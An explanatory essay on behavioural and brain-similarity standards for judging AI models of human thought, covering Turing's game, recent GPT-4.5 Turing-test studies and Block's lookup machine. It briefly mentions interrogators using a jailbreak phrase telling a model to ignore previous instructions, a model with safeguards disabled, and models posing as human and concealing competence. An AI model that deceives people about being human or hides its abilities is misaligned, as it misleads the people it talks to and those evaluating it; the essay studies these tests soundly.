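# Behaviour and Brain Similarity as Standards for Judging Artificial Models of Human Intelligence

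## What is being judged: passing for human, modelling human thought, being intelligent

Researchers compare artificial systems with human intelligence by two main standards. A behavioural criterion covers only what a system does: its answers, choices, errors or movements. A neural-alignment criterion scores how closely a system's internal activity matches activity recorded from brains. The behavioural criterion goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. According to *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, the neural-alignment criterion took shape between 2008 and 2014, when several laboratories worked out ways to score artificial networks against recordings from the visual system.

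A recent experiment shows why the choice of standard matters. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had volunteers hold two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a computer program, and then say which partner was the person. One of the programs was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large language model, which is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. When the researchers instructed it to play a humanlike character, the volunteers, who had only the text to judge by, usually picked it as the human. The researchers did not record brain activity or examine what happened inside the program as it composed its replies.

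### Three claims

People who hear of such a result tend to draw one of three conclusions, and often switch between them without noticing. The passing claim is that GPT-4.5 can pass for a human. The modelling claim is that GPT-4.5 is a good model of intelligence, meaning a good scientific account of how humans do what they do. The intelligence claim is that GPT-4.5 is itself intelligent.

The volunteers' verdicts are direct evidence only about whether the system passes for human, and only under the conditions of the experiment: typed text, five minutes, those volunteers and that character. Bergen is cautious about claiming more. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news report on the work, he says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The claim to model human thought concerns process. In *Neural network models and deep learning*, the neuroscientists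 Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) point out that a network that matches overall human performance at a task need not be a good model of how the human brain performs it.

A machine can pass for human without modelling human thought or being intelligent. Suppose a machine does well in Turing's game because a person is secretly operating it by remote control, a possibility that James Moor raised and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses. Studying the machine would not explain how people hold a conversation, because a scientist would find a person producing the answers and would still have to explain how that person did it. Nor would anyone credit the machine with its operator's intelligence.

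A network that predicts how one area of the visual system responds to photographs may be an excellent model of that area, even though it could not hold a typed conversation and few people would call it intelligent. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) note in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that most neuroscientists build partial models like this, and that such a model may capture its area well even if its overall behaviour is unlike a human's.

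A machine could be intelligent without passing for human or modelling human thought, a case that worried Turing himself. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He observed that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, yet nobody would conclude that the man could not think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that intelligent creatures might fail the test because they do not share our way of life or conventions of conversation, or because they refuse to play games of pretence. Such creatures would also be poor models of human thought. Feather and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines that outperform people, which researchers generally do not count as brain-like because their performance makes them easy to tell from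 humans.

The claim that a system models human thought and the claim that it is intelligent become more alike as the model becomes more complete. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, discuss an argument that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell made in 1973. Psychologists were testing one verbal hypothesis after another, such as whether a process is serial or parallel, and Newell doubted that the answers would ever add up to an account of the mind. He wanted them to build programs that perform the tasks, because only running a program shows what the proposed parts do in combination. If Newell was right, a finished model of human cognition would have to do everything that human cognition does. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model would be intelligent or would only simulate something intelligent. The question hardly arises for the partial models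 that neuroscientists build today.

### What there is to measure inside a network and a brain

The neural-alignment criterion compares what is inside a machine with what is inside a brain. The machines considered here are artificial neural networks, a class that includes large language models. Kriegeskorte and Golan describe a network as a set of units, each of which takes in several numbers and puts out one. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total. One common rule leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

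A unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2 outputs 0.7 for inputs of 3 and 1, because 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. For inputs of 1 and 1, the sum is 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.3, which is negative, so the unit outputs zero. A unit's output is called its activation.

Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer feeds the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012, takes in a photograph as a grid of 227 by 227 points, with three colour values at each, and passes it through eight layers. The sixth has 4,096 units. The eighth has 1,000, one for each category of object that the network can name. Training sets the weights: an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After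 training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new picture. A photograph of a mosque and a photograph of a teapot produce different lists of 4,096 activations in the sixth layer.

Such a list is the layer's representation of the picture. Researchers use "representation" for the pattern of internal activity that a stimulus evokes in a network layer or a brain area, without implying that the layer understands anything. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the word more strictly for brains. If a scientist can work out what a person is looking at from the activity of a brain region, the information is present in that region. In their sense, the region represents the object only if other parts of the brain also receive and use that information, which takes further evidence to show.

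A biological neuron receives signals from other cells at contact points called synapses and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a fibre. An electrode close to the cell picks up the spikes. The experimenter shows an animal a picture, counts the spikes that follow, and can compare that count with a model unit's activation. Calcium imaging, an optical method, records very large numbers of individual neurons at once. Both methods are invasive, so most such recordings come from animals.

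Most of the human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person lies in a scanner. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood, so the signal reflects neural activity indirectly. The scan covers the whole brain, divided into small cubes, or voxels, usually between one and several millimetres across. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that a single voxel can represent about a million cells. The signal is also slow. The review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* puts its peak about four to five seconds after the stimulus, by which time a person listening to a story has heard several more words. Scientists still disagree about how closely the signal follows the brain's activity. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human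 cortex* (2025) challenged the standard interpretation, reporting that in some voxels the signal and the tissue's use of oxygen move in opposite directions. Other researchers dispute how common such voxels are.

To compare a network with a brain, researchers present both with the same stimuli, such as a hundred photographs. The network's responses form a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit. The brain's responses form a table with the same rows and one column per neuron or voxel. The two tables have different numbers of columns, and the columns in one have no known counterparts in the other. An experimenter can measure every activation in a network exactly, as often as she likes, whereas brain recordings are noisy and cover only part of the tissue. Turning two such tables into one score is a large subject of its own.

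### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that understanding an information-processing device requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical material that carries out those steps.

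Two children and a computer can add 27 and 38 in three different ways. The first child writes the numbers in columns, adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1. The second starts at 27 and counts up 38 on her fingers. The computer converts both numbers into binary and adds those. All three get 65, so they do the same thing at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. If a programmer made the computer work in decimal columns and carry as the first child does, that child and the computer would share an algorithm and differ only in implementation, since the child uses a brain and pencil and the computer uses circuitry.

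Feather and colleagues place Turing's test at the computational level and their own proposal, the NeuroAI Turing test, at the algorithmic level. To pass the NeuroAI Turing test, a model must match behaviour and also differ from brains no more than brains differ from one another. They add that researchers could extend this test to the implementation level.

This is fair as a rough map, but behaviour reveals more about method than the map suggests. The finger-counter takes far longer over 27 + 38 than over 27 + 3, and the column-adder does not. If the finger-counter slips on 27 + 38, she is probably out by one, while the column-adder gets 55 if he forgets to carry. Timing and mistakes are behaviour, and they carry information about the algorithm. In one of the sample exchanges in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the answer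 comes back as 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and a person who dropped one carry would get the answer given. A machine that answered this way would be computing what a human would plausibly say when asked to add, rather than the sum itself.

Neural comparisons also leave a gap, because Marr's algorithmic level includes both representation and procedure, and Feather and colleagues measure only representations. Two children may use the same representation, writing numbers in decimal columns, but follow different procedures, with one adding from the right and the other adding from the left and going back to correct.

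### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

Much of the disagreement over both criteria arises because people use the same test in different logical roles. A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot hold without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Having four sides is necessary but not sufficient for being a square, and being a square is sufficient but not necessary for being a rectangle. Evidence is weaker than either because it only makes something more likely. A wet street is evidence that it has rained, but seeing a street-cleaning truck weakens that evidence.

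Turing treated success in his game as sufficient for intelligence and failure as inconclusive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* reads him this way, and infers that he was not defining thinking, since a definition would also have to make success necessary. The aliens who will not play games of pretence are therefore no objection to Turing, only to the view that passing is necessary for intelligence.

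The serious objections are to the claim that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. A system might produce all the right replies by a crude method that few people would call thinking, such as looking up stored answers. The computer scientist Shieber writes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that philosophers mostly regard the test as hopeless as a sufficient condition, yet if a machine really did pass a full version, refusing to call it intelligent would look like mere stubbornness.

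Treating a pass as evidence removes most of the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Turing's own formulation, with its percentages and five-minute limit, supports this reading. A pass is stronger evidence when the conversations are long and numerous and when both the interrogators and the human competitors are skilled. New facts can also cancel that evidence, as the discovery of Moor's remote control would.

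The same behavioural test plays a different role when the claim is that a system models human thought. Feather and colleagues hold that matching behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a model of a whole organism. They argue for necessity as follows. Let *f* turn a stimulus *x* into internal activity and let *g* turn that activity into behaviour, so that the organism's behaviour is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Let *f*′ and *g*′ be the model's versions. If *g*(*f*(*x*)) and *g*′(*f*′(*x*)) differ, then *f*′ differs from *f*, or *g*′ from *g*, or both, so some part of the model's internal processing is wrong.

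Matching behaviour does not imply matching internal processes. Suppose one system adds 1 to a number (*f*) and then doubles the result (*g*), while another doubles the number (*f*′) and then adds 2 (*g*′). Both turn any *x* into 2*x* + 2. Given 3, both put out 8, but the intermediate value is 4 in the first and 6 in the second. An observer who sees only the outputs cannot discover this difference, however many numbers she tries. Matching behaviour is also a necessary condition only for models of the whole organism. A model of a single visual area cannot hold a conversation, and often produces no behaviour that could be compared with a person's.

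## Behavioural indistinguishability: Turing's test and its results

### The game Turing proposed

Turing wrote that answering "Can machines think?" by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He described a game instead. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

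The bar in this version is the man's success rate. If men fooled the interrogator in 35 games out of 100, a machine that fooled him in 35 would do as well as the question requires. Later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and most modern experimenters simplify further: a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator does no better than he would by tossing a coin. In every version the players communicate only in text, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. (Proposals for an embodied Turing test, which also covers movement, give up that separation.)

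Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This was a guess about the state of the art around the year 2000, though people often treat it as a pass mark, so that a machine passes once it fools 30 per cent of its judges. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell a machine from a person more often than not.

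Most of the paper deals with objections, and the one from consciousness bears most directly on what passing the test could mean. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, one could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. Most people instead follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected Jefferson to extend it to a machine that could discuss its sonnet as well as a student can in an oral examination.

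The reply shows that people judge one another's minds without direct access to them, but not that they rely on conversation alone. Anyone who believes a stranger has thoughts also knows that the stranger has a brain like their own and grew up much as they did. They know neither of these things about a machine.

### Thought experiment or benchmark

Historians disagree about whether Turing meant anyone to run the game. Turing himself asked why not "try the experiment straight away", and answered that his question was whether imaginable computers would do well, not whether existing ones would. Building on that answer, Gonçalves (2025) points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing's paper gives little more than three pages to the game, six to the theory of digital computers and over eighteen to objections and learning machines. He reads the game as a device within a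 larger argument, which Turing used to put people and machines on an equal footing while he answered his critics. This reading explains why the rules keep changing, which other commentators have treated as careless design. Turing had been content with chess as a first testbed, but switched to language after Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as rule-bound and insisted on language. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, likewise said that the paper was meant less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" for taking machine intelligence seriously.

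Gonçalves traces the opposing practice of building programs and running the test on them to Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1966 described a chatbot called ELIZA. It followed a short script and mostly turned the user's statements back into questions, as a therapist might. Weizenbaum called his experiment with it a striking form of Turing's test. From the early 1990s the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner paid for an annual contest, and the program PC Therapist won the first three. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky publicly urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, such contests have declined since the late 2010s. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) likewise describes the test as largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago, so researchers had mostly lost interest in it before programs could pass it.

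Gonçalves goes further and holds that a machine built specifically to pass does not qualify. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it was bound to take on an intended form. Turing's 1950 paper is more permissive. In it he writes of giving the computer "an appropriate programme" for the game, and he expects a machine programmed to play it to make deliberate arithmetical mistakes to confuse the interrogator. He also took the experiment seriously, writing that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing it. Gonçalves is persuasive about the game's purpose, but less so in claiming that Turing would have disqualified a machine prepared for it.

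### Running the test on language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment with GPT-4.5. The 284 participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness" whom an interrogator had to recognise. The median game lasted eight messages and 4.2 of the five minutes allowed.

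Besides GPT-4.5, the programs were Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. Each language model received a prompt, written instructions that it processes before the conversation starts. In the short prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also asked the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose the persona prompt and the two leading models after a pilot study of five prompts and seven models, so the results show what some of the best available combinations could do.

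A program's reported win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. The interrogators' accuracy against that program is 100 per cent minus its win rate.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
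| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 fulfilled Turing's forecast, because interrogators correctly identified the human in fewer than 70 per cent of games against them. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within a few points of doing the same, which is a good reason not to use the forecast as a pass mark.

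Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted, rather than asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human, and in only 12 per cent did they test knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), and some cited only a feeling.

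Popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models trained on so much writing about these topics. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges. Undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers with almost every strategy, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots.

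### Why a pass needs a control

Calling a result of 50 per cent a pass creates a statistical problem. Let *w* be a program's true win rate, the share of games it would win in an endless series. Researchers usually start from the null hypothesis that *w* = 0.5 and reject it when the observed result would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true. The machine passes if they cannot reject it, that is, if they fail to show that judges do better than chance. They may fail for many reasons, including that the experiment was too small.

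Suppose a program wins three games out of ten. A tossed coin gives three or fewer heads in ten about 17 per cent of the time, so the result is not significantly below chance, and the program passes. If the program wins 30 games out of 100, the same win rate, it fails, because a coin does that badly only about four times in 100,000. A careless experimenter can therefore make a machine pass by running fewer games.

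Bored judges have the same effect, since an interrogator who clicks at random gives every program a win rate of about 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to detect this. It won 23 per cent of its games, which is far enough below half to rule out guessing in both groups, so the set-up could reveal a difference between a person and a program.

ELIZA is a crude control, though, because judges who can recognise a sixty-year-old script may still miss a smaller difference. Among the undergraduates, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45 per cent. With so few games, the 95 per cent margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 36 per cent, GPT-4.5's rate without its persona. An equivalence test is stricter. The researcher decides in advance which win rates count as practically equal to chance, say 45 to 55 per cent, and the program passes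 only if the whole margin of error falls inside that range. Passing takes about 385 games even if the judges split exactly evenly, and no program in this experiment played more than 254.

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona does not depend on any of this, because the experiment did detect a difference: its 73 per cent is significantly above half in both groups. But if judges pick the machine as the human in 73 per cent of games, the machine and the people are not, strictly speaking, indistinguishable, since a judge who learned to reverse her first impression would be right 73 per cent of the time.

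Jones and Bergen answer that real people differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might well win more often. They think judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of a human better than most of the human witnesses did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

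Because five minutes is short, a further study used fifteen-minute games. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, against 17 per cent for ELIZA. Only GPT-5's rate was above half by a statistically significant margin, and only just. In the five-minute games, interrogators had identified LLaMa-3.1 more accurately the longer they talked to it, which suggested that extra time would expose it, but tripling the time did not.

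In *Cultural Competence in Context*, a replication in Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is scarcer in training data than English and has markedly different formal and colloquial forms. They preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance. They asked the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to write its own persona prompt so that the result would depend less on their skill at prompting. Thirty-six people completed games with no time limit. At the end, 17 (47 per cent) identified the human correctly, 16 (44 per cent) chose the machine and 3 (8 per cent) were undecided.

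Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model passed. But with only 36 judges, the margin of error includes a true result of about 64 per cent right and 28 per cent wrong, which would be a clear failure. They also report no control test with a weak chatbot. Their best evidence that the judges were not merely guessing comes from the reasons judges gave after each exchange. Judges who relied on the model's known technical habits tended to be right, while those who relied on language were wrong significantly more often than right. In 23 exchanges a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. The judges had noticed a real difference between the witnesses but interpreted it the wrong way round, much as the Americans did with GPT-4.5.

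### Beyond conversation

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran similar tests on conversation and five other tasks. Two of these involved language (captioning an image and word association) and three involved vision (naming the main colour in an image, naming the objects in it, and moving the eyes over it). The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, and 1,916 human judges then took part in 72,191 tests. In most of these, a judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. This is harder for the judge than Turing's game, because there is no human rival for comparison.

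The researchers summarise each task with a score called imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

Perfect judges score 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For captions, judges recognised 67 per cent of the human answers and 46 per cent of the machine answers, an average of about 0.57. The score was 0.53 for word association and 0.57 for conversation, and the figures for the vision tasks are similar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who called everything human would also score 0.5, by getting all the human answers right and all the machine answers wrong. They checked that judges did not do this, and mixed in obviously artificial answers to catch inattentive judges.

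In one of these checks, the researchers laid a person's recorded eye movements over the wrong picture, and judges did no better than chance at spotting the problem. They caught only gross anomalies, such as an eye that never moved. Human judges are therefore poor at assessing eye movements, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model's eye movements are humanlike.

The researchers also built AI judges. For captions, they converted each one into a list of numbers reflecting its wording and meaning, then trained a simple algorithm, a support vector machine, to separate human captions from machine ones. Without seeing the images, it recognised 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions, while people recognised 67 and 46 per cent. A similar algorithm correctly identified about 80 per cent of both human and machine eye movements. Human judges did better than the algorithm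 only on colour naming. In conversation, the algorithm and the people recognised human speech about equally well, but the algorithm recognised more of the machine's, although it judged single sentences and the people read whole conversations.

Training accounts for part of this advantage. When Zhang and colleagues gave the algorithms only as many labelled examples as some human judges had received, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversation. Untrained AI judges can be very poor. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. Still, the trained algorithms' success shows that the human and machine answers differed systematically and that people overlooked the difference. This matters for the claim that such a system models human thought, because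 a scientist testing whether a model behaves as people do should look for any difference in the data, including those a casual reader would miss.

The same study found almost no connection between how well a model imitates people and how it scores on ordinary measures of quality. The evidence for this comes from captioning, where standard scores measure how closely a caption agrees with reference captions. A model called GIT outscored one called BLIP, yet BLIP was the better imitator. To explain why the two can differ, the researchers give the example of a picture of a half-hidden dog that most people take for a wolf. A machine that also answers "wolf" is wrong but humanlike.

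### What a pass establishes

Jones and Bergen say the test measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A pass shows that a particular group of judges, talking for a set time about topics they chose, picked a particular program over particular human rivals at least as often as chance would predict. Changing any of these conditions can change the result. LLaMa-3.1 without the persona did about as well as its human rivals among Prolific workers, who picked it as the human 47 per cent of the time, but it failed among undergraduates, who picked it 26 per cent of the time. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

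The format of the test matters as much as the people involved. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, judges who read finished conversations struggled to tell people from machines. In a later live game with one judge, one person and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the judges were right every time. They could now choose their own questions, and the model sometimes said it was an AI when the topic became sensitive. With a version of LLaMa-3 whose safeguards had been disabled, the judges made some mistakes, but their accuracy improved as the exchanges went on.

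The programs in all these experiments are no longer the newest, and the judges' knowledge will become outdated too. People who learn that chatbots can write slang will stop treating slang as proof that a writer is human. A program that passed in 2025 or 2026 could therefore fail if the same test were run again later.

### Fallible judges

An old complaint about the test is that people are too easily fooled. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the test measures the observer's gullibility. Weizenbaum's users readily attributed understanding to ELIZA, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen's results seem to support the complaint, because ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o.

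Gonçalves shows that this would not have surprised Turing, who wrote in 1948 that how intelligent people consider something depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Turing still chose ordinary interrogators, and Gonçalves thinks one reason was that experts err in the other direction, since people who can explain how a machine works are inclined to deny that it is intelligent.

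The three-player format deals better with gullible judges. In a two-player game, where the judge talks to one partner and says "human" or "machine", a gullible judge calls everything human and every program does well. With two witnesses, the judge has to choose between them and is equally generous to both, so gullibility alone pushes the result towards 50 per cent and cannot produce 73 per cent. Gullibility also makes weak programs look better than they are, which is why the ELIZA control matters. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, rather than out of generosity.

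Judges also hold mistaken ideas about machines, and choosing between two witnesses does not correct them. Using better judges might help. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more accurately than other people, although a short round of practice with feedback did not significantly improve accuracy. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often, and they suggest testing experts, paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise. Even perfect judges would see only the conversation, so they could not tell whether a machine composed its replies or looked them up in an enormous table, as Ned Block's imaginary machine does.

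### Playing dumb

The opposite complaint is that the test is too hard, or hard in the wrong way, because the machine has to deceive while the person need only be honest. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recalls that in 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected that a program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble" to succeed. They wanted computing to extend human abilities instead. The experiments support the idea that a machine must conceal some of its competence. In Jones and Bergen's games, a witness's not knowing something was among the reasons associated with accurate verdicts. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish study tells the model to aim to seem like a credible ordinary person, rather than to seem intelligent or helpful.

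Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail for this reason. He offered the test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so such failures do not invalidate it. Zhang and colleagues in effect carried out his example of a man who tries to pass for a machine. They asked people in the live game to imitate a machine's answers, and the judges still identified everyone correctly.

The larger problem is that passing the test depends on more than a system's intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the short prompt and 73 per cent with the persona, a paragraph about slang and shyness. The network and its weights were the same in both conditions, so the higher win rate came from the instructions and not from greater intelligence.

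Jones and Bergen defend the persona on the grounds that every program, including ELIZA, needs some kind of instructions, and that further training could build the same manner into the model without a prompt. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed. They argue less convincingly that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the people it meets. The human witnesses had no instruction to play a vivid character, and the judges' most common reason was style, so a well-chosen manner could beat a real person who typed plainly. Jones and Bergen suggest that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the bigger obstacle to seeming human. For a program that can already answer the questions, the hard part is manner, and the two prompts differ mostly in manner.

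## Can the same behaviour come from a different process?

Someone who judges a system by its replies sees only a sample of them. To conclude anything about how the system thinks, she has to infer how it would answer questions she never asked, and then which process would produce those answers. Turing gave an example in which she cannot predict the other answers. The philosopher Ned Block gave one in which she could know every reply and still be wrong about the process.

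### A program nobody could predict

Turing's example comes from his reply, in the 1950 paper, to the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. Turing agreed that nobody could write such rules. For example, a driver may meet a traffic light showing both red and green. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people follow knowingly, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man squeaks if you pinch him. People might obey a complete set of such laws without anyone having discovered them.

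Turing described a small program to show that a failed search for laws proves little. He had set it up on the Manchester computer using 1,000 units of storage, and it replied to a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Later writers call this Turing's Wager.

He suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for the attempt. At one question every two seconds, that allows about 16 billion questions. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, so after a thousand years the observer would have tried one in every 630,000. She would need to find a pattern to work out the answers for the rest.

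The replies would give her enough information. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, 1,000 units allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs, or about 10³⁰¹. A wrong program has only about one chance in 10¹⁶ of matching any given reply, so some twenty replies should in principle eliminate every program that behaves differently from the real one. But she cannot run 10³⁰¹ candidates to find out which ones remain.

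Turing chose a program that was meant to be opaque, and much human behaviour is far more regular than its output. Still, he estimated the brain's storage at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, so a psychologist who works from behaviour alone faces a much bigger search than the one Turing's program posed. The basic argument for looking inside is that an engineer with access to the Manchester machine could have read the program out of its store.

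### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asked whether a system would be intelligent if we knew it would reply sensibly to anything. He first improved the view he meant to attack, so that it defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed or playing stupid, and "sensible" so that the definition would not depend on judges, who may be gullible or prejudiced.

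This view also seems to escape a standard objection to behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mental state is a matter of what one does or would do. The objection is that behaviour can be faked, as when an actor screams convincingly without being in pain. It is much harder to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

Block's machine is meant to produce the same behaviour as a person by a different process. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and records on tape those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies coherent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When she answers with C, it finds the conversations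 that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types the fourth sentence. A smaller version stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing she might say. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, and other philosophers have nicknamed Block's version Blockhead.

The argument then runs:

1. In a test of fixed length the interrogator can type only finitely many things, so a finite table could hold a sensible reply to each.
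2. A machine with that table has the capacity to reply sensibly, whatever she types.
3. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly does not guarantee intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. It does not require an intelligent system to work as people do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and psychologists found that their minds ran on quite different mechanisms, Block thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. The idea that different mechanisms can produce the same mental capacity is called multiple realisability. Block denies intelligence only to systems whose processing is as elementary as the machine's.

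Timing will not reveal that the machine is using a table either, although it did distinguish the child who added on her fingers from the one who added in columns. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points out, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), that the table can store, with each reply, when each character should appear. The machine would then pause longer over 40,803 divided by 203 than over 347 plus 702, as Aunt Bertha would. Hesitations and slips are therefore good evidence about a process only if nobody has copied them into the machine.

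### Could the table exist?

If the interrogator types 200 words in all, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one string on each atom would cover about one in 10⁷²⁰ of the strings.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but excluding them does not help much. Ordinary English carries about five bits of information per word, so there are still about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, possible 200-word passages. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, though he admits that parts of his estimate are arbitrary. McDermott estimates more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ for about fifty exchanges of longer messages.

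Premise 1 is therefore false if "could" means "could in our universe". Block replies that he needs only logical possibility, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that physics rules this out, because a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

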